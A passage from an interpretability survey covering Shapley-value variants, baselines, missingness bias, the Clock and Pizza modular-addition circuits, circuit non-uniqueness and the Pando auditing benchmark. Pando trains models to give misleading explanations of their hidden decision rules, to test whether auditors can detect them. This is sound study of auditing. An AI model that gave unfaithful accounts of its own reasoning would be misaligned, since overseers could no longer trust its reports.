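Frye and colleagues answer that interventional values are a poor test of what a model does, because its behaviour on unrealistic combinations of features is uncontrolled. They generated data with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the rare outliers, the first five features were centred on the opposite value. Their model detected all the outliers, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Interventional explanations failed this test about a quarter of the time with very little noise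 and two thirds of the time at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations had far fewer errors.

The interventional scores were wrong because mixing features from different cases creates new outliers. This is good evidence that unrealistic inputs can distort an explanation. But Frye and colleagues had generated the data themselves, so they could sample its conditional distribution exactly, which is rarely possible with real data.

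They also proved that if a classifier outputs the true probability of the label, its conditional values describe only the data, because v(S) becomes the probability of the label given the known features. To check this, they trained a model to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, and trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of those drugs. The average gain in accuracy from adding each drug agreed with the original model's conditional scores.

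Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the application. Interventional values are "true to the model", and conditional values are "true to the data". The researchers tested one application of each kind.

In the first, Chen and colleagues used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, one at a time, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. In the second, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes when the model was a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest.

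Each test favors the method that did better on it. The loan test changes one feature while keeping the others fixed, which is almost how interventional scores are defined, and real applicants may be unable to change one feature alone. In the gene test, the correct answer came from the simulated biology rather than from the model. Chen and colleagues found that interventional values work about as well as conditional ones when the model spreads its weights over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while estimating the conditional averages took six hours.

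*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both approaches, but notes that giving credit to a feature the model doesn't read is sometimes useful. It can help reveal that a lender's model relies on a stand-in for a characteristic the lender left out, as in redlining. Such credit is only a reason to investigate further, since harmless correlations produce it too.

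*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a method in between. It multiplies each output by the probability of its input, so impossible inputs contribute zero. If the two copies are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, the method gives each feature a score of 0.25 at (1, 1) for both f and g, so a feature the model doesn't read can still get credit.

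*Causal Integrated Gradients* uses knowledge of which feature causes which. The method passes credit from an effect back to its cause, so if x₁ causes x₂ and the two are always equal, x₁ gets all the credit for both f and g. If x₂ causes x₁, x₂ gets all the credit instead. This suits biologists looking for the gene that drives a process, but it doesn't show which gene the model uses.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts using explanations found one variant of Shapley values the clearest. This variant draws each missing feature independently of the others, so it creates even more impossible inputs than the ordinary interventional version.

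### Shifting the inputs and the baseline

Two models can also agree on every real case when they take their inputs in different units. Suppose f(x) = x takes the original values, and g(x) = x − 2 takes the same values with 2 added. For a case with an original value of 1, f receives 1 and g receives 3, and both return 1.

| Method | f at 1 | g at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 3 |
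| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 for both | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion, baseline 0 for both | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients or occlusion, baseline 0 for f and 2 for g | 1 | 1 |

Both scores of 3 are calculated correctly, since g returns −2 at a baseline of 0 and its output rises by 3 from there. But an input of 0 to g represents a case that f would receive as −2, so the two explanations compare the same case with different reference cases. Shifting the baseline by the same amount as the inputs fixes this. Implementation invariance does not apply here because the two functions are not equivalent, as f(1) = 1 and g(1) = −1.

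Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a separate requirement for such cases, called input invariance. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same digits shifted to values from −1 to 0. They kept the weights the same and changed the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. Both networks classified 98.3 percent of the digits correctly.

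The gradient, guided backpropagation and a related method called PatternNet gave both networks the same heatmaps. Integrated gradients did too when the baseline was a black image, but not when it was zeros. Gradient times input and LRP gave the two networks different heatmaps.

The zero baseline fails because zero means black for the first network and white for the second. Sundararajan and Najmi's version of affine scale invariance converts the baseline together with the input. For example, someone who compares 20°C with a baseline of 0°C should compare 68°F with 32°F. Keeping 0 would change the baseline to 0°F, which is about −18°C.

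Next, Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image and adjusted the network to cancel it. The pattern then appeared in the heatmaps from integrated gradients with both baselines. Their black baseline used the lowest pixel value in the dataset for the whole image, so it couldn't match a shift that varied from pixel to pixel. Adding the pattern to the baseline would have solved the problem.

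In a similar experiment with a drawing of a cat, the cat appeared in the explanation of a digit. Of the methods in that comparison, only PatternAttribution was unaffected, because it chooses its reference point from how the inputs vary in the data, which adding a fixed image doesn't change. Interventional Shapley values should also be unaffected if their background examples go through the same conversion as the input.

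Kindermans and colleagues mistakenly suggest that the gradient passed only because the networks had the same weights. If g(x + m) = f(x) for every x, where m is the shift, then by the chain rule the gradient of g at x + m equals the gradient of f at x, whatever the weights are, but guided backpropagation has no such guarantee.

### Why masked inputs mislead

Models are trained on complete photographs and sentences, so training does little to determine their outputs when half of an image is black. Black-box methods depend on those outputs. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studies the resulting distortions, which it calls missingness bias.

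Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Masking generally moved the classifier's predictions towards "healthy", so an occlusion method would treat irrelevant regions as evidence of a tumour.

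Filling a hidden region with plausible content can bring the hidden object back. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), an image-filling model reconstructed hidden rose hips from traces left at the edge of the mask. Making the mask slightly larger removed the traces, and the classifier's confidence then fell significantly. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) points out that it is also hard to separate the effect of the filling model from that of the classifier. Simpler replacements aren't necessarily neutral either, since a standard image classifier assigned a class with high confidence to some common baseline images.

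Developers can also adapt the model by training it on masked inputs or by using a transformer, which Jain and colleagues found can leave out parts of an image more naturally. But Sridhar and colleagues found that built-in support for missing features made the bias worse for decision-tree models on two medical datasets.

The paper's method, MCal, corrects the model's outputs without changing the model or using its internals. It replaces the logits z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that predictions for masked inputs match those for the same inputs unmasked. It reduced the bias on image, text and table data, often more than retraining did.

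On brain scans, the regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also preserved the prediction better after the MCal correction. This improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because MCal trains predictions on masked scans to match those on unmasked scans, and the test measures how well they match. MCal does this even when the mask hides the tumour, so it could remove some real effects along with the bias.

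### Switching off activations instead of pixels

ConvAD, the method introduced in *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025), avoids masked images by feeding the complete image into a convolutional network and switching off the activations that correspond to the hidden region. It tracks the region from layer to layer by calculating what fraction of each activation's inputs is still visible. In the paper's experiments, it set an activation to zero only if none of its inputs were visible. If nothing is hidden, the output is exactly the same as the original network's.

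ConvAD finds small sets of pixels that are enough for the network to keep its classification. For a photograph of an ibex, only ConvAD's set included part of the animal. Every set found with ordinary masking lay outside it, and the network still classified the image as an ibex because the masking colour affected its decision.

Chanchal and colleagues tested three networks on 150 images from each of three datasets. They pasted the selected pixels onto plain coloured backgrounds and checked whether the network still gave the same class. ConvAD's average score was 30 to 40 percent better than those of other methods, and no single masking colour was consistently best. When they pasted ConvAD's pixels onto photographs of other objects, the network gave the same class only about 20 percent of the time at the strictest setting. A few pixels on a plain background are also unlike the training data,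 so the first test still has some of the problem that ConvAD is meant to solve.

Some information still leaks through activations at the edge of the hidden region, because these activations combine visible and hidden pixels. ConvAD also needs access to the network's internals and currently works only for convolutional networks.

Because ConvAD uses those internals, it also loses implementation invariance. Suppose one network outputs ReLU(x), and another adds 1 to this activation in a normalization step and subtracts 1 in its last layer. The two networks agree on every input, and both return 3 at x = 3. If ConvAD sets the activation just before the last layer to 0, the first network returns 0 and the second returns −1, so the output drops by 3 in the first network and by 4 in the second.

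## Two networks that do modular addition in different ways

Some white-box methods, such as DeepLIFT, can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. This is a fault if an explanation is supposed to describe the function. But researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how trained networks compute their outputs, so they need explanations that differ when the internal computations differ.

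Networks that do modular addition show what such an explanation would miss. Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. With p = 12, as on a clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59. They found that networks with perfect accuracy could use different algorithms, and named the two main ones the Clock and the Pizza.

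### The Clock

The networks represent each number as a list of activations, its embedding, which they learn during training. In both kinds of network, the embeddings place the numbers on circles. On one of these circles, the number a is at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p,

and the whole number k sets the spacing. With p = 12 and k = 1, the circle is an ordinary clock face with 30 degrees between neighbours.

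The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles of the two numbers. It finds the position of the sum with two formulas from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer. For 10 + 3 on the clock face, the angles are 300 and 90 degrees. Their sum, 390 degrees, points in the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each get 0.87.

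These formulas multiply activations from one number by activations from the other. Attention can do this, but a ReLU layer can't do it directly.

### The Pizza

The Pizza algorithm starts with the same circles but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or exactly opposite that angle. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle.

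The network still has to double the angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and |x| is just ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score is about

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The correct answer to 0 + 1 scores 0.97, but the correct answer to 10 + 3 scores only 0.26, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite on the clock face. The numbers 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores 0. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some come close. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

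### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention weights were constant. They used two main tests.

Gradient symmetricity measures whether changing the first number's embedding affects a score in the same way as changing the second's. The Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. For an exact Clock, the cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs.

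Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference a − b. It is the standard deviation of this score among input pairs (a, b) with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A network that implemented the Pizza algorithm exactly would have a distance irrelevance of 0.

| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
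|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

All three results suggest that the network with constant attention uses the Pizza algorithm and the other uses something closer to the Clock. When the researchers removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent.

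The 75 percent figure reflects how much the formulas overlap. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that a Clock formula explained 81 percent of the variance in artificial Pizza scores, so a good fit to one formula doesn't rule out the other. That paper also used distance irrelevance to classify networks it had trained with several learning rules, and all of them scored between 0.976 and 0.990, well on the Clock side.

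Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Some networks may have been hybrids, with a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy had circular embeddings. Others placed the numbers on lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later study.

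### Same answers, different scores

The Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers but different scores, so they are functionally equivalent if F is the answer but not if F is a score.

This changes what an attribution method should return. The table gives Shapley values for the inputs 10 and 3 on the clock face, with (0, 0) as the baseline and a single circle, assuming that each network follows its formula exactly:

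| Output explained | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the answer 1 | (−0.18, 0.32) | (−0.48, −0.13) |
| Whether the network answers 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The explanations in the first row differ only because the scores differ. The second row is the same for both networks and doesn't show how either one adds.

Distance irrelevance is a black-box test, so anyone who can see the scores can use it to tell a Clock from a Pizza without looking inside the network. But a program could defeat the test with a small change, by dividing the Pizza's scores on each circle by the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is never zero when p is odd. The Clock and the Pizza would then give identical scores for every pair of numbers, so no method that only queries pairs of numbers could distinguish them, even though the Clock would still multiply and the Pizza would still average.

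### One algorithm or two

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025), argues that the two algorithms are both versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle, and combining several circles leaves one number. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of p.

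McCracken and colleagues accept that the underlying circuits can be very different. They compare this to two programmers writing the same search procedure, one with a linked list and the other with a queue.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the circuits match too. They examined the values entering the first ReLU layer after attention in Zhong and colleagues' trained networks. In both networks, these values formed a filled disc, as averaging would produce. The values should have formed a circle if attention had already added the angles. The researchers conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

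Their statistics support a weaker conclusion. They trained hundreds of networks and compared where the neurons were most active. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, networks with ordinary and constant attention were only 0.03 apart, and both were at least 0.17 from networks that receive the two embeddings side by side. On gradient symmetricity, however, the two attention types were 0.78 apart, which their own table labels a very strong difference, yet they describe the two as very close under all metrics. They also found a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks with the second-order terms that a Clock requires. Ordinary attention therefore seems to produce a mixture more often than a pure Clock, but ordinary-attention and constant-attention networks are not the same.

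The answer also depends on how detailed the description is. "Put the numbers on several circles, find the direction of the sum on each and combine the results" describes both algorithms, but it would describe only one if it also specified whether the network multiplies or averages.

### Two different questions

The purpose of attribution is to identify which inputs account for an output. The algorithm is irrelevant to that purpose, which was one of the original reasons for the implementation invariance axiom. The two input numbers are equally necessary for the answer 1, so (0.5, 0.5) is a reasonable attribution for both networks.

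Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network computes its output. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that the function a model computes fully describes its behaviour, but interpretability requires understanding the process behind it. An explanation that can't distinguish a network that multiplies from one that averages doesn't capture that process.

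These positions conflict only if someone claims that one explanation can show both how a network adds and how much each number contributed. A diagram of the Pizza algorithm would answer the first question but be a poor answer to the second, and the reverse is true of an attribution of (0.5, 0.5).

This doesn't justify the different scores DeepLIFT gives the ReLU networks f and g. The scores depend on where each network subtracts 1, but you can't work out where that happens from the scores (2, −1). DeepLIFT's result is therefore less reliable as an attribution, and it doesn't help explain the mechanism.

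Mechanistic explanations should also be invariant to changes in a network's weights that leave its algorithm the same. For example, reordering the hidden units shouldn't change the explanation from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm.

Sun and Toneva tested a measure with this property. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, with different weights and architectures, all more than 96 percent accurate. Their measure compares internal activations and is close to 1 when two sets of networks are indistinguishable. It was high for networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

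### When a network counts as running an algorithm

Sun and Toneva knew which algorithm each network ran because they had built the algorithms in. For an ordinary trained network, researchers need a rule for deciding which algorithm it runs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose one based on interventions. Under this rule, each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network, and changing that part must have the same effect as changing the variable.

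Their example is an algorithm that receives two pairs of objects, checks whether the objects in each pair match, and then checks whether both pairs gave the same result. In a small network they built by hand, two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These values are equal only when x₁ = x₂, so the two units together represent the variable "the first pair matches". In a trained network, earlier researchers had found such variables only after rotating the activations, that is, treating weighted combinations of units as the parts.

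The rule becomes useless if the mapping between network and algorithm is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there are no limits on the mapping. A Pizza network would then also count as a Clock. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, but this assumes that networks store information linearly. Researchers doing mechanistic interpretability therefore have to decide which differences matter, just as those using attribution have to choose a baseline.

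### Many circuits in one network

Even with a fixed rule, a single network can have several mechanistic explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, with 45,543 possible interpretations in total, or about 536 per circuit. They also started with candidate algorithms and searched for them inside the network, which gave 159 valid mappings. Larger networks had more competing explanations.

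One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose one hidden unit computes "x₁ or x₂", another computes "x₁ and x₂", and the output is 1 when the first unit is on and the second is off. The output unit could be computing "first and not second" or the XOR of the two hidden units. These rules differ only when the first unit is off and the second is on, which no input can cause. This ambiguity is like the one between models that agree on all real data, except that it occurs inside a single network.

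Two later papers looked at when this happens. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* trained small networks on similar logical tasks and found that larger hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections were only weakly related to whether its circuit was unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, a language model can have several accurate circuits for the same task with little overlap. A large model has so many connections that some different subsets inevitably add up to nearly the same result.

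Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested real language models with two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 selected neurons often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 3 of the 10 questions where the full group did so for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This was more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

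One reply is that different circuits can still be the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models as they copied a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits for common and rare tokens differed, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and swapping internal activations between groups showed that the activations were interchangeable. Except in the smallest model, a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers that used two separate rules.

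This reply doesn't work in every case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also compared circuits from different but defensible analyses and found that those circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. A more pragmatic standard is to accept an explanation if it helps people predict or control the network. The Pizza explanation does well by this standard because it correctly predicted that removing circles would cause errors at particular differences between the inputs. This is a much harder test than the one a circuit passes by reproducing the network's usual outputs.

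### What studying outputs can do

Output-only methods avoid these disputes because they don't require interpreting what the parts of a network are doing. They also work on new architectures without changes, whereas LRP needed new rules for attention. But some white-box methods also work on more than one architecture. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could measure gradient symmetricity in networks without attention because those networks also had embeddings and gradients.

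Another advantage is that outputs are often what people care about. Someone can find out whether a network adds correctly by testing all 3,481 pairs of numbers from 0 to 58, whichever algorithm the network uses.

Internal evidence takes more interpretation and can mislead. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities. The correct answer's lead over the alternative fell by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The zeroing result alone could therefore mislead a researcher into thinking that the neurons held information about the answer.

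Most systems have too many possible inputs to test them all, but knowing the mechanism can help researchers choose which ones to test. Suppose an image classifier recognises dolphins by blue water when there is any, and by their shape otherwise. Explanations of its outputs on ocean photographs would reveal only the first rule. A researcher who found the units that respond to shape would know to test the classifier on dolphins out of the water. Similarly, someone who knows a network uses the Pizza algorithm can start by testing pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on its circles.

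## Explaining language models with and without access to their internals

One way to measure what internal access adds is to have an investigator predict a model's answers to new questions, with and without a white-box tool. But the investigator can also ask a language model to explain itself, so a tool may appear useful only because the investigator didn't ask for an explanation. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that controls for this by training some models to explain themselves truthfully, some to give misleading explanations and some to give none.

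### Models with known rules

The researchers trained copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Each input lists ten fields. Five have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as price. A randomly generated decision tree, which checks between one and four of the fields, determines the right answer. In one of the simplest trees, the answer is yes for any used car and no for any new one.

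Each copy trained on 100,000 examples, and the researchers discarded copies that did not follow their rule on more than 95 percent of new inputs. The training answers came in three forms:

- Faithful: the answer and the true reason, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70".
- Unfaithful: the correct answer with a reason taken from a different tree, which uses none of the same fields.
- No explanation: only yes or no.

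With 20 copies for each combination of decision, tree depth and explanation type, there were 720 models.

The investigator consists of two other language models. GPT-5.1 receives ten random inputs with the trained model's answers and writes down the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 more inputs. GPT-5.1 may also receive either the trained model's own explanations for the same ten inputs or the output of a white-box tool for them. The researchers obtain the explanations by starting the trained model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue.

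The gradient tool measures how much the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" responds to small changes in each token's embedding. RelP (relevance patching) does the same with a backward pass modified by the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The logit lens applies the model's final output step to earlier layers to show which words score highest at each layer. A similar tool lists the words whose embeddings are closest to a layer's activations. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break activations into features with short descriptions, such as "car brands". Circuit tracing maps how such features influence each other and the answer.

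### What the investigator gained

The table gives the percentage of the 90 answers that the investigator predicted correctly:

| Extra information | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Closest words | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
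| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Truthful explanations helped more than any white-box tool, while misleading ones were worse than having no explanation. For models without explanations, the gradient added 2.9 percentage points and RelP added 4.7. Most of the other tools stayed within about one point of the investigator with no extra information. Zhong and colleagues describe all of the other tools this way, but circuit tracing was 1.7 points lower in one column and 2.3 points lower in another.

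These differences are small relative to the 90 percent confidence interval for each average, which is about two points either way. However, every investigator worked with the same models and inputs, so the comparison is more reliable than it looks from the separate intervals.

The tools were better at finding the right fields than the exact rule. The F1 score falls if the investigator's rule names wrong fields or omits right ones. RelP raised it from 61.6 to 78.4 percent for models without explanations. With four-field trees, F1 rose from 34.0 to 56.7 percent, but accuracy rose only from 57.2 to 60.8 percent. A four-field tree has 15 splits, and knowing the fields does not reveal the threshold at each split.

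To find out why most tools failed, the researchers looked at the tools' scores for the two-valued fields in the car models. With the logit lens, 47 percent of the variation in scores depended on which field was being scored, and only 2 percent on whether the rule used that field. With RelP, the figures were 3 and 56 percent. A feature for "BMW" is active whenever the input mentions a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision.

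Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent, Claude Code, try to improve the investigator. It tested 78 versions in about 25 hours, but the best was only one or two points more accurate than RelP.

### Gradients of text

RelP, the most useful tool in this test, relies on LRP rules, and several LRP rules can give different explanations for equivalent networks. Implementation invariance is therefore not a good guide to which tool will help most on an ordinary trained model.

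Even the plain gradient is not invariant here if the input is the text. Suppose a model's score is 3e₁ + 2e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are one-number embeddings of the words in two fields. A second model doubles every e₁ and halves its weight to 1.5. The two models give the same score for every text, but their gradients are (3, 2) and (1.5, 2), which reverses the ranking of the fields. The models are equivalent as functions of text but not as functions of embeddings. Multiplying each gradient by its embedding would remove the difference.

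### What more queries could reveal

*Pando* includes a proof that limits how much any tool can help. If an ideal investigator has already seen some answers and explanations, a tool can raise its accuracy by at most

√(I/2),

where I is the information that the tool's output adds about the new answer, measured in nats. If I is 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points. If the tool adds no information, an ideal investigator gains nothing.

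GPT-5.1 does not reason perfectly from the answers it already has, so a tool could also help it make better use of them. One of the paper's comparison methods suggests that this matters. A simple program generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that matched the ten answers and predicted the other 90 by a vote among them. Without any internal access, it scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 percent in the three columns, about as well as the gradient tool. However, the program had the advantage of being designed for a rule that was known to be a decision tree.

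RelP's lead also depended on the number of queries. With only three answers instead of ten, it grew to about 10 points for models with no explanations or misleading ones, and it shrank as the number of answers increased. The investigator couldn't choose its queries, but an auditor who could would change one field at a time and see whether the answer changed. The researchers did this to confirm which fields each model used, resampling each field 10,000 times while keeping the others fixed. Since outputs alone were enough to find the fields, internal access mainly saved queries in this test.

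Real audits may be harder than the tests in *Pando*, which use a small model and label every input field, with hidden rules that depend on at most four fields. A hidden behaviour in a deployed model could depend on something the input only implies. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in *Pando*'s easy setting are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. Sparse autoencoders may have been at a disadvantage in these tests because they had learned their features from the original model, before it acquired its rule. However, mixing ordinary text into the training data, which might have kept those features useful, did not improve their results.

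### When an interface returns only text

Yes-or-no answers are easy to compare, but when a model writes a paragraph and the interface hides its probabilities, an explanation method needs another way to measure how much the answer has changed. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested two approaches to estimating how much each sentence of a prompt influenced a chosen sentence of the answer.

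One method, a version of LIME, removes random sets of sentences from the prompt, asks the model for a new answer each time and measures how closely that answer matches the chosen sentence. It uses BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, so a paraphrase still counts as a match. A linear formula fitted to the results gives each prompt sentence a score. A typical prompt in the experiments had 15 sentences, and the method tried 1,000 of the 32,768 possible combinations.

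The other approach, the paper's own method ESCI, makes no calls to the model when it explains an answer. It collects 20,000 prompts and answers and trains a network to recognise which parts of a prompt and an answer belong together. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a chosen answer sentence and leave out those that don't. ESCI needs fewer calls in total than LIME once a user has more than 20 prompts to explain.

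In the main test, models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. Rezaee and colleagues gave the model only the selected facts, then only the remaining ones, and used another model to score how well each new biography supported the original sentence. The table gives the difference between the two scores, so higher is better:

| Who or what selected the facts | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
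| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| The model that wrote the biography | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI came close to LIME while using far fewer resources per explanation. On this measure, it beat a model's explanations of its own answers only for Llama, though Rezaee and colleagues state this for the models generally. Gemma's own selection gave the best result for that model. Access to Llama's probabilities improved LIME's result slightly, from 0.131 to 0.149.

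The random result looks worse than it should because random selection picked only a few facts, which left most of the prompt in the other half of the test. A method's result therefore depends partly on how many sentences it selects.

ESCI also learns which sentences tend to occur together, and these associations don't necessarily show which sentences change the answer. When asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six", the model explained it using a box of cookies. ESCI gave 0.82 of the credit to the instruction "Explain like I'm five", while Gemini gave 0.80 to the question itself. Both are plausible, and nobody knows the correct split.

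### Networks with known attributions

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network detects one pattern of atoms in a molecule, and the correct explanation is the atoms in that pattern. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules, so any error in an attribution comes from the explanation method.

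The table gives the average chance that a method ranks a random atom in the pattern higher than a random atom outside it, with ties counting as half. Each network has two versions. One limits its output to at most 1, and the other outputs the largest value found at any atom.

| Method | Limited output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.999 | 0.971 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.989 | 0.987 |
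| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| Gradient times input | 0.500 | 0.971 |

The plain gradient does no better than chance with the limited output because that output has flat regions. If one atom completes the pattern with strength p, the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − p), the function from Sundararajan and colleagues' 2017 example. Its computed slope is 0 whenever p is at least 1.

On the other version, gradient methods have trouble when a molecule contains the pattern twice, because the gradient of a maximum reaches only one of the two copies and the other gets no credit. Sampled Shapley values, which need only the model's outputs, do best on this version.

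The weakness of sampled Shapley values is sampling noise. With the limited output, they ranked every atom correctly in only 3 of 22 molecules for one of the larger patterns, while integrated gradients did so in all 22. More samples improved the results. Matuszek and colleagues tested sampled Shapley values on at most 100 molecules per pattern because of the computation required, so the averages for this method are less certain.

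### Where integrated gradients fail

For one pattern, integrated gradients ranked some atoms wrongly in about 15 percent of molecules, even with the limited output. These errors occur because every atom and bond is only partly present along the path from the baseline to the input.

One hidden unit in this network detects a nitrogen atom bonded to at least four carbons. Each carbon's contribution is the product of three numbers, one each for the carbon, the nitrogen and the bond. At a fraction t of the way along the path, the unit's activation is therefore

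ReLU(4t³ − 3).

This value is 1 for the complete molecule but only 0.65 at t = 0.97. At that point, a small increase in any of the four carbons raises the activation and, through later layers, the output. In one molecule, a carbon outside the pattern got more credit this way than two atoms inside it, even though the network detects the pattern with or without that carbon.

The researchers then deliberately worsened the problem by rewriting the network for a simple pattern so that its activations passed through four extra layers, each of which also depended on neighbouring atoms. The new network still classified a million molecules correctly, but the share of molecules that integrated gradients ranked perfectly fell from 100 to 7.6 percent.

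This does not violate implementation invariance, because the two networks agree on real molecules but not on partly present ones. A smaller example shows how that can happen:

F = x₁ and G = x₁ + x₁x₂(1 − x₂).

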